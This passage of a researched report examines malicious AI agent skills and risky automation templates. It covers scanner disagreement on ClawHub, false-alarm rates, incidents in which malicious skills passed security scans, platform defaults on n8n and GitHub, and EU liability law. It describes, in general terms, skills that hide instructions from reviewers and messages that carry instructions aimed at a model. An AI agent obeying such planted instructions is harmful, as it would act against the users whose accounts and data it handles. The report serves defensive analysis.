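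Running a skill can reveal what it does, but this takes longer and misses delayed attacks. Some malicious skills are also designed to get past human reviewers. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) is part of a series that analysed 35,878 skills.

### How often do scanners agree?

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub at the end of May 2026. By then, ClawHub checked skills before listing them. VirusTotal supplied antivirus results, a second scanner applied static rules, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector used a model to look for risky instructions and excessive access. Another AI model, usually GPT-5.5, then gave the final verdict based on all three results and information about the skill's origin. It judged 61.9 percent clean, 37.8 percent suspicious and 0.3 percent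 (206 skills) malicious.

| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of the 206 malicious skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 72.8% |
| Static rules | 6.6% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 6.8% |
| None of the three | 47.2% | 24.3% |

More than half of the skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 468 (0.7 percent) were flagged by all three. Of the flagged skills, 82 percent were flagged by just one scanner.

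SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills but very few of the malicious ones, because it looks for risk rather than malice. It gave its highest risk score to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer. The skill uses the user's existing login, which is risky, but its description explains this openly, and the final verdict was "clean".

A warning can also be useful when nobody meant any harm. A remote control for Roku televisions, published by a well-known OpenClaw maintainer, got a "suspicious" verdict because it could also take commands through the messaging service Telegram, with no clear limit on who could send them. The description barely mentioned the Telegram access.

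The right-hand column doesn't measure the scanners' accuracy. A model, not a person, labeled the 206 skills malicious, and its input included the scanners' results. VirusTotal may look good partly because the model relied on its results. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which run two of the systems in the comparison, but they disclose these limits and have published the data.

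### Why most alarms are false

A scanner can be accurate on individual skills and still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose 0.5 percent of skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 95 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of harmless skills. On a marketplace with 100,000 skills:

- 500 skills are malicious, and the scanner flags 475 of them.
- 99,500 are harmless, and it flags 4,975 of them.
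- It therefore raises 5,450 alarms, of which 475, or about 9 percent, are correct.

The same calculation as a formula:

```text
P(malicious | alarm) = (0.005 × 0.95) / (0.005 × 0.95 + 0.995 × 0.05)
                     ≈ 0.087
```

The result depends heavily on the share of skills that are malicious. The table shows results for the same scanner at the share Liu and colleagues found in January and at the share Koi found on ClawHub during the attack.

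| Malicious share | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues) | 152 | 4,992 | 3% |
| 0.5% (the example) | 475 | 4,975 | 9% |
| 11.9% (ClawHub, 1 February) | 11,305 | 4,405 | 72% |

Most of the scanner's alarms would therefore have been correct during ClawHavoc, but most would have been false once ClawHub had removed the malicious skills. If 0.5 percent of skills were malicious, the scanner would have to flag fewer than 0.5 percent of harmless skills for half of its alarms to be correct. That is about a tenth of the rate in the example.

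This also affects how to read published test results. Liu and colleagues report that their full method was right 99.6 percent of the time when it called a skill malicious, but half of the skills in that test were malicious. Of the methods they tested that used only static rules, the best was right in at most 1.1 percent of its alarms.

The scanner in the example is still useful. It cuts the number of skills people need to review from 100,000 to 5,450. At ten minutes each, that takes about 900 hours instead of nearly 17,000. Only 25 malicious skills remain among the 94,550 it didn't flag, or about one in 3,800.

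The false alarms become a bigger problem if the marketplace shows them to users without review, because a newcomer who sees warnings on most popular skills can't use them to tell which to avoid. ClawHub rated more than a third of its skills "suspicious", and over 90 percent of the popular ClawHub skills that Guo and colleagues tested failed their model-based audit.

Requiring two scanners to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss most of the malicious skills on ClawHub. The three scanners raised 190 flags (150 + 26 + 14) on the 206 malicious skills, and 156 of those skills had at least one flag. At most 34 could therefore have had two or more, so requiring two flags would have caught no more than 17 percent of the malicious skills.

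### Looking at the project around a skill

More context can resolve some false alarms, such as those about security-testing skills that search for passwords. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore compared flagged skills with the GitHub projects that contained them.

The share of skills flagged as risky varied widely between marketplaces. ClawHub flagged 46.8 percent of its skills, skills.sh 23 percent and SkillsDirectory 6 percent. When five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, they flagged 8,402 between them but agreed on only 33.

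The team then sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 model had flagged as high-risk, and used an AI model to compare 2,887 of them with the surrounding documentation and code. Only 15, or 0.52 percent, still looked suspicious.

That figure is a share of the skills that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills. The sample also excluded ClawHub, where ClawHavoc took place, because ClawHub's skills have no surrounding GitHub project.

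The method may also miss malicious skills. In the 15 remaining cases, the skill matched its project, but the project itself looked suspicious. A harmful skill in a project that looks legitimate might therefore not be counted, and an attacker could write documentation that makes a project seem safe. Two researchers checked a small sample by hand and judged all 18 available projects harmless. This is encouraging, but the result would still be plausible if up to about 15 percent of the projects were malicious.

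Even so, the study suggests that most of the alarms were false, and the extra check cost only about a cent per skill. A marketplace could use the check to decide which alarms a person should review first.

### When a skill passes and turns out to be malicious

Several incidents since the summer of 2026 involved skills that had passed automated checks. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security company AIR got a harmless fake skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA in June. AIR said the skill reached 26,000 agents.

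Attackers added malware later to the imitation skills that Zenity Labs described. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads of one family of malicious skills. Download counts are easy to inflate, so the number of people affected is unknown.

In November, AIR described an attacker who had been publishing "improved" versions of popular coding skills since July. These versions used a genuine, signed program to load malware on Windows. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker's original account was gone, but 487 public repositories, 413 of them forks, still contained the malicious files. One of the skills was still listed on skills.sh, where three security audits had marked it "PASS".

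Three passes are weaker evidence than they seem if all three scanners trust a signed program or don't examine the file it loads.

When a marketplace only links to GitHub, a listed skill can also be hijacked. If a developer changes their account name, a stranger can sometimes register the old name and put a different skill at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that could be taken over this way, including one with 2,032 downloads. They registered the abandoned names themselves to keep attackers out. ClawHub avoids this problem by hosting the files itself.

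Older marketplaces had similar problems. Koc and colleagues summarise a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. It found that vetting was weak, information about permissions was incomplete, and developers could change the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it. Another study showed that attackers could choose a name that Alexa would confuse with a real skill's, much as some ClawHavoc skills used misspellings of "clawhub".

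Browser extension stores have also struggled to apply what they learned from earlier cases. Many extensions that broke the rules resembled ones the stores had already vetted, and some stayed available after researchers found them. Research cited by Liu and colleagues found that 74.8 percent of malicious packages on PyPI reached users.

These records suggest that a single check before publication isn't enough, even for a large company. ClawHub's daily scans are an improvement because they can catch a skill that changes or malware that antivirus companies identify later, but the scans don't remove copies people have already installed.

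### Which skills should people review first?

People can't review millions of skills, so the order in which they review them matters. Seddik simulated what would happen if reviewers could check only 100 GitHub repositories. The simulation used records from before 1 April 2026 to rank the repositories and later records to test each ranking.

Seddik assumed that reviewers removed every high-risk skill from the 100 repositories, then counted how many later adoptions of such skills this would have prevented, including copies of copies.

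| How reviewers choose the 100 repositories | Later high-risk adoptions prevented |
|---|---|
| Most GitHub stars | 0.5% |
| Most likely to be copied from, according to Seddik's model | 14.9% |
| Best choice with hindsight | About 25% |

For the same amount of work, Seddik's ranking prevented about 30 times as many adoptions as the ranking by stars. It works because most copies come from a few repositories, many of which have few stars. About a quarter of the prevented adoptions were indirect copies, which reviewers would not have had to look at.

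Even with hindsight, reviewers could prevent only about a quarter of the high-risk adoptions. Roughly half of all such adoptions came from new skills that weren't there to review on 1 April, so reviewers would have to repeat the review regularly. They would usually have some time, because new skills spread slowly at first.

Seddik's "high-risk" flag marks what a skill can do, not whether it is unsafe, so real reviewers would keep some flagged skills and prevent fewer adoptions than in the simulation. The ranking is also little help against attacks like ClawHavoc, in which new accounts upload hundreds of skills that nobody has copied yet. ClawHub needs automatic checks to catch those. Seddik's list is more useful for finding risky skills in the collections that people already copy.

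## Which platform settings protect people who cannot check a template?

A scanner protects people only from templates it recognises as dangerous. A platform can also limit what every template does, which helps people who can't judge a workflow or skill themselves. The most dependable limits need no decision from the user, but they break some legitimate templates, and people then teach each other to switch them off. Researchers have measured the effect of only a few of these settings. For most of the others, the platforms have documented the change but not how much it improved safety.

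### Leaving the author's keys behind

n8n stores keys and passwords separately from workflows, and its newer package format never includes them. When someone imports a package, n8n links each step to a matching credential in that installation or creates an empty one for the user to fill in. Matching saves work, but it also removes a moment at which the user might have noticed which accounts the workflow uses. Axonius' *Importing and Exporting Workflows* describes a similar rule on a platform for security teams, which leaves out credentials and other sensitive inputs and warns the user to enter them again after importing.

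These rules mainly protect the author's accounts, and they miss keys that the author put in the wrong place. A key typed into a web-request node is still exported with the other settings. An n8n package also includes the values of variables unless the person exporting it excludes them. In *Preparing workflow JSON for sharing publicly*, a forum user describes asking Claude to find identifying details in a workflow and then replacing them by hand, which was slow and easy to get wrong.

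A template with no built-in keys can still be dangerous to the person who imports it. In February 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's automated audit *n8n-workflow-builder* found no built-in keys in the 19 files of a skill that contained n8n templates. The skill still failed, mainly because one template passed chat text to an AI agent that could run code and contact other websites.

### Importing a workflow switched off

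According to n8n's *Save and publish workflows*, all edits stay in draft until the user publishes them. A template pasted into the editor therefore doesn't start answering emails until the user publishes it. Teradata's data analysis software goes a little further by removing schedules from imported workflows, according to Teradata's *Node Information During Workflow Import/Export* (2022), so nothing runs on a timer until the user sets a new one.

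The pause prevents a template from running before its new owner has looked at it. But a newcomer who can't judge the settings will probably publish it anyway, and a test run may send real messages even before then. n8n's packages also include a workflow's published state. Including it suits a company moving its own tested work between servers better than someone importing a stranger's template.

Agent skills often have no such pause. Claude Code, for example, can use a new skill as soon as someone copies it into an existing skills folder.

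Keeping drafts separate from live workflows can also delay a fix. In *Change from "Save/Activate" to "Publish" for workflows*, tmalaher-telus reported being "burned several times" after forgetting to publish changes to smaller workflows that a main one relied on. n8n's list of workflows didn't show which ones had unpublished changes. Someone who adds a missing login to a webhook could also forget to publish the change and leave the version without a login running.

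### Requiring a login on public triggers

A platform could refuse to activate a webhook until the user chooses a login method or confirms that strangers should be able to call it. n8n 3.0, in beta since 27 October, does something similar for Slack triggers. In *Preparing n8n for v3*, Münch (2026) expected the stable release in early December.

n8n requires a verification secret for these triggers. The user has to copy it from Slack's settings, paste it into n8n and publish again. If people upgrade without doing this, their existing Slack workflows will stop receiving events.

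The version 3.0 change list has no such rule for ordinary webhooks. When skull99 asked for a safer default, one reply pointed out that users must activate a workflow before it goes live, which already gives some protection. This protects forgotten experiments, but not a workflow in daily use.

A login doesn't suit every webhook, since a public contact form has to accept strangers. A login also verifies the sender without checking the message. Slack's signature shows that a request came from Slack, but any channel member may have written the text, which could include an instruction aimed at the model.

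### Giving a template less access

GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, gives every workflow a temporary token for working with the project's repository. In 2021, GitHub (2021) let owners restrict this token to reading the code, but kept read and write access as the default. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new repositories. A workflow that needs more has to request it in its own file:

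```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
```

With the new default, a copied workflow that has no permission settings can't change the project's code, even if it could in the author's project. An author can still request write access, but the request is visible in the file, and a platform could show it to the user during import.

The change did not apply to existing repositories and organisations. A new repository inherits the setting of the organisation that owns it, so a project created today in an old organisation may still start with write access.

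GitHub (2023) reported in June that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need. It released a tool that monitors a workflow as it runs and recommends the minimum permissions. GitHub's announcements specify who gets the safer default, but they include no figures from before and after the change, so readers can't tell from them how much it reduced unnecessary access.

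### Sending the platform less data

With IFTTT's broad tokens, users don't have to approve each recipe separately. *Securing User Data in Online Integration Platforms* (Chen, 2023) describes minTAP, which limits what the platform can read without requiring separate approvals.

Suppose a rule posts a Slack message when an email arrives from the user's bank between 9 am and 5 pm. The message needs only the sender and the subject line. Without minTAP, the platform also receives the body of the email, which might mention the user's salary, and it receives emails that arrive at night too. With minTAP, the rule works as follows:

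1. The user creates the rule with a browser extension installed, and the extension works out which data the rule needs.
2. The extension signs this information and stores it with the rule on IFTTT.
3. When IFTTT asks the email service for new messages, it passes on the signed information.
4. The email service checks the signature, blanks out everything the rule doesn't need and sends the rest. Outside the chosen hours, it can withhold everything.

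Chen tested minTAP on 34,419 public IFTTT rules that handled private data. It removed a median of four pieces of data per rule, such as email addresses or links to private files. Of the 376 rules with code, 84 percent could use it to skip the action. When a rule does this, minTAP can withhold all of the rule's data, a median of five pieces.

minTAP protects users from the platform and from anyone who breaks into it, but not from a dishonest recipe author. If malicious code in a recipe uses the address of a private photo, minTAP will treat that address as necessary. IFTTT itself wouldn't have to change, but each service that supplies data would have to update its connection to IFTTT, and users would have to trust the extension.

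Chen also describes eTAP, a stronger protection that encrypts the data so that the platform can run a rule without reading any of it. In tests on ten rules, eTAP added an average of 70 milliseconds (55 percent) to each run and reduced the number of rules the system could process by 59 percent.

Some users would welcome such limits. In every focus group for *Tapping into Privacy* (2023), participants talked about sharing less data. One wanted a service to look at their fridge only while they were using the app. Another suggested telling the service whether a phone was on the Wi-Fi instead of giving the phone's location. These comments don't show how many people would use minTAP, because installing an extension takes more effort than liking the idea in a discussion.

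### Do warnings and reminders work?

A platform can also warn people and leave the decision to them. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested this with code examples. They trained a program to recognise insecure encryption code on Stack Overflow and found that 99.4 percent of the insecure examples had a secure alternative for the same purpose.

They then gave 27 people, mostly students, one hour to complete five programming tasks. The instructions didn't mention security. Eleven participants used ordinary Stack Overflow pages. The other 16 saw a warning on insecure code, links to secure alternatives and a reminder whenever they copied an insecure example.

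| Task | Secure solutions with warnings and reminders | Secure solutions without them |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an encryption method | 86.7% | 81.8% |
| Create an encryption key | 84.6% | 40.0% |
| Accept only the right server's certificate | 76.9% | 33.3% |
| Create a starting value for encryption | 46.2% | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Choose a secure connection version | 38.5% | Lower, but possibly by chance |

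Overall, the group with warnings produced significantly more secure solutions and did just as well at getting the code to work. But the numbers are small. In a group of 16, for example, 84.6 percent must be 11 of 13 solutions.

The warnings alone didn't stop people from copying insecure code. Both groups copied about one insecure example for every four secure ones. But people who saw the reminder tended to discard the insecure code and look for something else, while the others pasted it into their solutions. Fischer and colleagues therefore think the reminder accounted for much of the difference, although they didn't test it separately. People clicked the links to alternatives only 22 times in total, so the links had little effect.

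For templates, this suggests showing a reminder when the user is about to publish a workflow, not just on the page where they found it. The reminder would have to name a safer option, because a newcomer, unlike a programming student, can't look for better code. Most people could choose an option such as "Save replies as drafts".

Wrong advice can also do harm. Four of the insecure starting values came from examples that the program had wrongly recommended as secure. A platform that labels templates "safe" would sometimes make the same mistake, and its users would be less likely to notice.

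Similar reminders have worked for phone apps. In one study cited by Fischer and colleagues, messages about what data apps were collecting led 95 percent of participants to review their permissions, and 58 percent of those tightened them further. An automation platform could send such a message a week after an import, when it has a record of which permissions the workflow has used.

### When approval becomes routine

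Few public AI workflows include an approval gate, but a platform could add one to every imported template. The platform might save outgoing emails as drafts, or hold payments and deletions until the user approves them. This would have protected the person who imported the "fully automatic" version of Supira's email template without knowing it lacked the draft step.

The platform would have to decide which actions need approval, and it couldn't do so by node type alone. The same Gmail node can send a daily summary to the workflow's owner or a promise of payment to a stranger. A rule based on the recipient would separate those cases but miss a harmful message sent to a familiar address.

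Asking people for approval too often is a serious problem because they soon start clicking without reading. Suppose a workflow adds 190 rows to its owner's spreadsheet each day and sends ten messages to customers. At 15 seconds per decision, approving everything would take the owner 50 minutes a day, while approving only the messages would take two and a half minutes.

The experiment by Fischer and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that people ignore such requests. In the task about secure connections, every insecure solution from the group with warnings came from code that the site had clearly marked as insecure. These participants ignored the warnings within an hour, but the experiment didn't follow anyone through weeks of approvals, so it can't show how quickly attention fades or how many requests a day are too many.

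### Showing what changed since the source version

A comparison with the source could reveal an edit that made a template less safe. For the "fully automatic" copy of Supira's template, the important part would be short:

```text
Source:  resource = Draft     operation = Create
Copy:    resource = Message   operation = Reply
```

A newcomer may not understand those two lines, so the platform would have to translate them into something like "This version sends replies without letting you read them first". It could list changes to triggers, permissions and outside addresses above changes to wording or layout.

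n8n already has some of what this requires. Its history panel lets users track changes to their own workflows and return to an earlier version, according to n8n. But this history isn't part of an exported package, so the next person can't see what the previous owner changed. For agent skills, GitHub's gh skill command at least keeps a record of the source.

A comparison wouldn't help if the first version was already unsafe. It also depends on an accurate record of the source, and someone publishing a harmful copy could delete that record or name a different source. The platform could make this harder by automatically recording the source during import and keeping the record when the user publishes a new version.

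### Strict settings break templates, and people switch them off

n8n has tightened several defaults in its two latest major versions, describing its aim for version 2.0 as "secure by default" in n8n's announcement. These settings limit what a template can do even if its author is careless or dishonest. The changes and the ways to undo them appear in n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* and the equivalent list for version 3.0.

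| New default | Version | How users can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| No steps that run commands on the computer | 2.0 | Remove the step from the list of blocked nodes |
| Code steps can't read the server's environment variables, which often hold keys | 2.0 | Change one setting to "false" |
| File steps can use only one folder | 2.0 | Add other folders |
| Unverified add-on nodes don't load | 3.0 | Change one setting to "true" |

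Zapier's 2021 ban on code in published automations was stricter still. Rules like these can stop legitimate workflows. In *[v2.2.3] Cannot publish/activate workflow*, a user who had upgraded from version 1 found that workflows with a command step no longer ran, and asked which settings would fix this. n8n has since added a migration report that lists the workflows an upgrade to version 3.0 will affect. People can then replace a blocked step before it fails, so they have less reason to remove the protection in a hurry.

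Users also pass on instructions for removing the block. In the forum thread *Execute Command Node has removed*, one member replied to usmanrehmani by quoting n8n's documentation, including a setting that unblocks every node at once. The documentation also explains how to unblock only the node a user needs, but that takes more work than copying a ready-made line. The advice may be reasonable for somebody who wrote their own workflow, but the setting applies to the whole installation, so the next template they import can run commands too.

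These posts show that people exchange such advice, but not how many follow it. Template authors have a similar incentive to give it. A template that needs an unverified add-on won't work in version 3.0 unless the user switches that protection off, so its author will probably tell users to do that.

A platform can weaken its own protection by leaving it off by default. When someone imported a workflow from a web address, the n8n server fetched that address, which could expose systems that only the server could reach. n8n had a check against this, but left it off. According to Sinha (2026), n8n declined a report about the problem in May 2026, and the attack still worked on a default installation in June. Version 3.0 removes this import option from the editor and adds addresses to the check's block list, but its list of changes doesn't include turning the check on.

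npm's recent change shows how a platform can allow exceptions without giving up the whole protection. Users of version 12 can approve install scripts for one package at a time, and npm records each approval in a file that the rest of the team can see, as Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*, explains. n8n could similarly let a user allow command steps in a single workflow. An attacker who took over that workflow could still run commands, but a newly imported template could not.

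## Who should be responsible for the safety of shared templates?

Suppose a volunteer publishes a free n8n workflow that takes a booking number and returns the customer's name, address and phone number. It starts from a webhook with authentication set to "None". A travel agency with six employees imports it so that another of its programs can look up bookings. Months later, an employee asks for help on a forum and posts a screenshot that shows the webhook's URL. A stranger tries one booking number after another and downloads the details of 3,000 customers.

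The volunteer, the marketplace, the platform and the agency could each have prevented this leak. Under EU law in December 2026, the agency is responsible to its customers, and the volunteer has almost no duties under product rules. The legal change most likely to prevent such leaks takes effect in December 2027, when companies that sell installed software will have to supply it with secure defaults.

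### What could each party have done?

| Party | What it knows | What it can change | What it can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | How the workflow works, but not who uses it or with what data | The original, but not the copies | A few hours of unpaid work |
| Marketplace | What every listed file contains | Listings and warnings | Automatic checks, but few human reviews |
| Platform | How its own settings work | Defaults for every user | Engineers and lawyers, if it is a large enough company |
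| Agency | What data it holds and who needs it | Its own copy | A consultant for a few hours, if it sees a reason to hire one |

On n8n's own template site, the same company is both marketplace and platform.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Suppose 400 firms import the workflow. The volunteer could have added a login in ten minutes before publishing it, while an hour's review at each firm would take 400 hours. If the firms' copies followed their source as often as Seddik found that skill copies do, a correction after publication would reach only about 84 of the 400 firms.

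By this test the volunteer should pay, at least for this one workflow. But a volunteer earns nothing from the workflow, can't afford the claims of 3,000 customers, and can avoid the risk by not publishing. Changing n8n's default would take longer than ten minutes, but it would help every author who forgets to add a login.

### The agency's duty to its customers

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data to protect it appropriately. The agency made that decision when it connected its bookings to the workflow, so these rules apply to it even though it got the workflow from a stranger. It must report a serious leak to the data protection authority, and its customers can claim compensation. To avoid paying, it would have to prove that it was in no way responsible, which would be hard after it put an open webhook online.

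The agency could try to recover the money from the volunteer. But authors often share free code under a licence such as MIT, which provides it "as is", without warranty.

### Is a free workflow a product?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code".

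A workflow's JSON file probably fits that definition because it determines which steps n8n runs, though someone could argue that it only contains settings for n8n's own code. The European Commission's March draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) includes source code that another program interprets. But it describes source code as written in a programming language. An agent skill's SKILL.md file may contain only English, so the instructions that control the agent may not count as code, although the scripts in the skill's folder do.

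The Cyber Resilience Act is unlikely to make volunteers responsible for the templates they share, because it covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission approved its final guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, sharing open-source code on a public repository generally doesn't count as placing it on the market. The March draft of the guidance also excluded sample code in tutorials, a description that fits many public n8n templates.

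An author can lose this protection even without charging for the template. The table applies the final guidance, as summarised in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), to open-source templates.

| What the author does | Does the Act treat it as commercial? |
|---|---|
| Charges for the template | Yes |
| Requires an email address for marketing before the download | Probably, because the user pays with personal data |
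| Adds a donation link | No, unless the donation works like a price |
| Offers separate paid consulting | Not for that reason alone |

An author who sells a template for €20 could therefore become a manufacturer, who must handle its security flaws for as long as people are likely to use it, normally at least five years. Software developers have complained about this burden. A post quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, calls the requirements "extremely heavy" and says that the five years start again with every purchase. The claim about restarting is probably wrong for downloaded software, because the Commission, in its March draft, treats all copies of a version as entering the market on the day the seller first offers it.

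### Which version of n8n does the Act cover?

The Act applies to software that people install, but usually not to software they only open in a browser, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. If the agency runs n8n on its own server, the software could fall under the Act. If it uses n8n's cloud service, the same webhook setting probably isn't covered, although medium-sized and larger cloud companies have security duties under a separate EU law. This is awkward because newcomers are more likely to choose the cloud version, which they don't have to install.

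A company that offers both free and paid versions of open-source software has only the lighter duties of a "steward" for the free version, and authorities can't fine stewards. Under the Act, software is open source only if its licence lets people use, change and share it freely. People often call n8n open source, but its licence restricts some commercial uses. If that means its free version doesn't meet the definition, n8n would have the full duties of a manufacturer for that version too.

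### Secure defaults from December 2027

From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must supply products "with a secure by default configuration", according to the annex reproduced by SpringLex. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product, so a freelancer who builds custom software for the agency could agree with the agency to leave a protection off.

The Commission's March draft gives the example of an ordinary product that can connect by either a secure or a less secure method. The manufacturer should turn on the secure method by default and allow the other only where compatibility requires it. By the same reasoning, a new n8n webhook should require a login until the user turns that requirement off. n8n could reply that some webhooks must accept requests from strangers, and that a random address and a separate publishing step already give enough protection.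 The Act bases its requirements on a risk assessment, so it isn't certain that n8n would have to require a login by default.

Official technical standards could settle such questions, but the EU had recognised none under the Act by mid-September 2026, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026). A safer default would also do little for workflows that people have already shared with the setting at "None".

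A company that builds other people's components into a product must check them, even if a volunteer made them. The European Union suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates and whether public databases list flaws in it. A company that finds a flaw must fix it and tell the maintainer. This could get some fixes back to the original authors, but the agency has no such duty because it doesn't sell the workflow.

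### Would anyone warn the other 399 firms?

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting in their products. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Serious security incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month.

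If attackers used a bug in n8n to get past a webhook's login, n8n would have to report it. But the travel agency's webhook worked as configured, so n8n could reasonably say its product had no flaw to report. The volunteer isn't a manufacturer, so this duty doesn't cover them. The agency has to report the leak to the data protection authority, but nobody has to tell the other 399 firms that their copies have the same open webhook.

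### Who pays under the new liability rules?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that enter the market or are put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. People who suffer damage from a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The manufacturer may also be liable if the defect is a missing security update.

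The directive covers software however people access it, including through cloud services. But its introduction, quoted by Lexaris, excludes information and "the mere source code of software". In its March draft, the Commission concluded that code itself isn't a product under the directive, though national law might still make its supplier liable. A JSON file could therefore be software under the Cyber Resilience Act without being a product under the liability directive. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that the directive also excludes non-commercial open-source software.

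Even if the workflow were a product, the directive would not cover the leak itself. The directive compensates people, not companies, so the agency has no claim. Its customers could claim for an injury, for damaged property or for private data that the product destroyed or corrupted, but not for a breach of privacy alone. For example, someone might be able to claim if a defective backup program deleted their family photos, but not if it exposed their home address to a stranger.

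### What must a marketplace do?

Hosting free software on an open repository doesn't by itself make a site responsible under the Cyber Resilience Act. The site becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially. An organisation that supports an open-source project over the long term, including by hosting it, can have a steward's duties. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* lists steward status among the concerns the guidance leaves unresolved.

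Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site that hosts other people's files, such as a template marketplace, isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about if it acts quickly once it finds out. It must give people a way to report illegal content, but it has no general duty to search for it.

Reporting templates to a marketplace works better against malware than against carelessness. A skill that steals passwords is illegal, so a marketplace that ignored a credible report of one could become liable. A free workflow with an open webhook is probably legal, so the marketplace could leave it online even after a report.

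Sites where consumers buy from businesses must also collect sellers' identities and, if they learn that a product was illegal, contact recent buyers. Sites run by small companies are mostly exempt. These rules don't cover the leak either, because the volunteer isn't a business and the agency isn't a consumer. But a similar duty would suit templates well. A marketplace that recorded who had imported the workflow could send all 400 firms the same warning.

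### Voluntary rules

Voluntary codes partly fill these gaps. The British government's code of practice for app stores, first published in 2022, asks stores to check apps for security before listing them and to let users report malicious ones. Under the code, if an app has gone two years without an update, the store should ask the developer whether they still support it. The same rule would be useful for template sites, where an abandoned workflow can look the same as a maintained one.

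The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published principles for package registries in 2024, arranged in levels from almost no protection to advanced. The first level includes support for two-factor login and a way to report vulnerabilities. The highest requires two-factor login for every maintainer and supports signed origin records. These measures make it harder to hijack an author's account, but they wouldn't have stopped an honest volunteer from forgetting to require a login on a webhook.

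The security organisation OWASP addresses its advice to the people who build AI systems. Its 2025 list of the main risks in language-model applications includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. OWASP recommends narrow permissions and human approval for high-impact actions. This advice fits agent skills and email workflows better than the booking workflow, which doesn't use a language model.

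Sites can also leave the checking to users, as GitHub does with agent skills. This is honest, but checking is what newcomers are least able to do.

### Should anyone be free to publish?

Much of what is useful on n8n or GitHub exists because people can share their work without asking permission. Supporters of open publication want to keep it that way and rely on scanners to catch malware. Free software developers have argued for years that legal duties would drive volunteers away. Fermigier describes their alarm when the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, and how lawmakers later exempted individual contributors and projects that nobody monetises.

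A scanner could easily find the booking workflow's problem, because the file shows an open webhook leading to customer records. It would also flag workflows that are open on purpose, such as public contact forms, but a warning would give the agency a chance to check.

The main objection is that the people who bear the risk have no say. The agency's customers didn't choose the workflow or see any warning about it, and nobody has to fix the template after a scanner flags it. Open publication therefore works well when users experiment with their own data, but it needs some other protection when a business runs the workflow on its customers' data.

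### Should stores approve templates first?

Reviewers at a curated store check templates before listing them, so newcomers don't have to. One competent reviewer could have noticed the open webhook before any of the 400 firms imported it. Reviewers can also ask for things a scanner can't evaluate, such as a clear explanation of who is supposed to call the webhook.

People publish far too many templates for stores to check them all. GitHub alone had about 1.88 million distinct SKILL.md texts in July 2026. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 180 people a full year, and authors would keep changing them in the meantime. Stores would have to choose which templates to review, and would probably favour those from well-known authors and companies that could pay for a review.

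Curation could also give a few stores a lot of power. Apple and Google decide which apps most phone users can easily install, and have charged many developers commissions of up to 30 percent. A dominant store for AI automations could do the same, or delay templates that work with a competitor's service. Offering a small curated collection alongside openly published templates would avoid most of these problems, as long as people can still install templates from elsewhere.

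### Should users stay responsible?

The case for making the agency responsible is that only it knows what the workflow does in practice. The volunteer may have tested the workflow with invented bookings, where an open webhook was harmless, but the agency connected it to 3,000 real customers. Those customers have a contract with the agency and know where to complain. The risk of having to compensate them gives the agency a reason to hire a consultant or buy insurance.

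This reason has little effect on a firm that doesn't know it has a problem, and nothing in the workflow showed the agency that it had one. Holding the agency responsible may get the customers some compensation, but it does little to prevent the leak, and a firm with six employees may not have the money to pay everyone. The duty still makes sense, because without it nobody would be answerable to the customers, but it needs support from someone who can make the safe choice easier.

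### Should platforms pay for leaks?

A platform can protect every user at once, and a company that earns money from automations can usually afford to pay a claim better than a volunteer. Liability would also give the platform a reason to change unsafe defaults. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament who favours stricter rules: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." In October, lawmakers disagreed over whether to revive the separate AI liability rules that the Commission had withdrawn in 2025.

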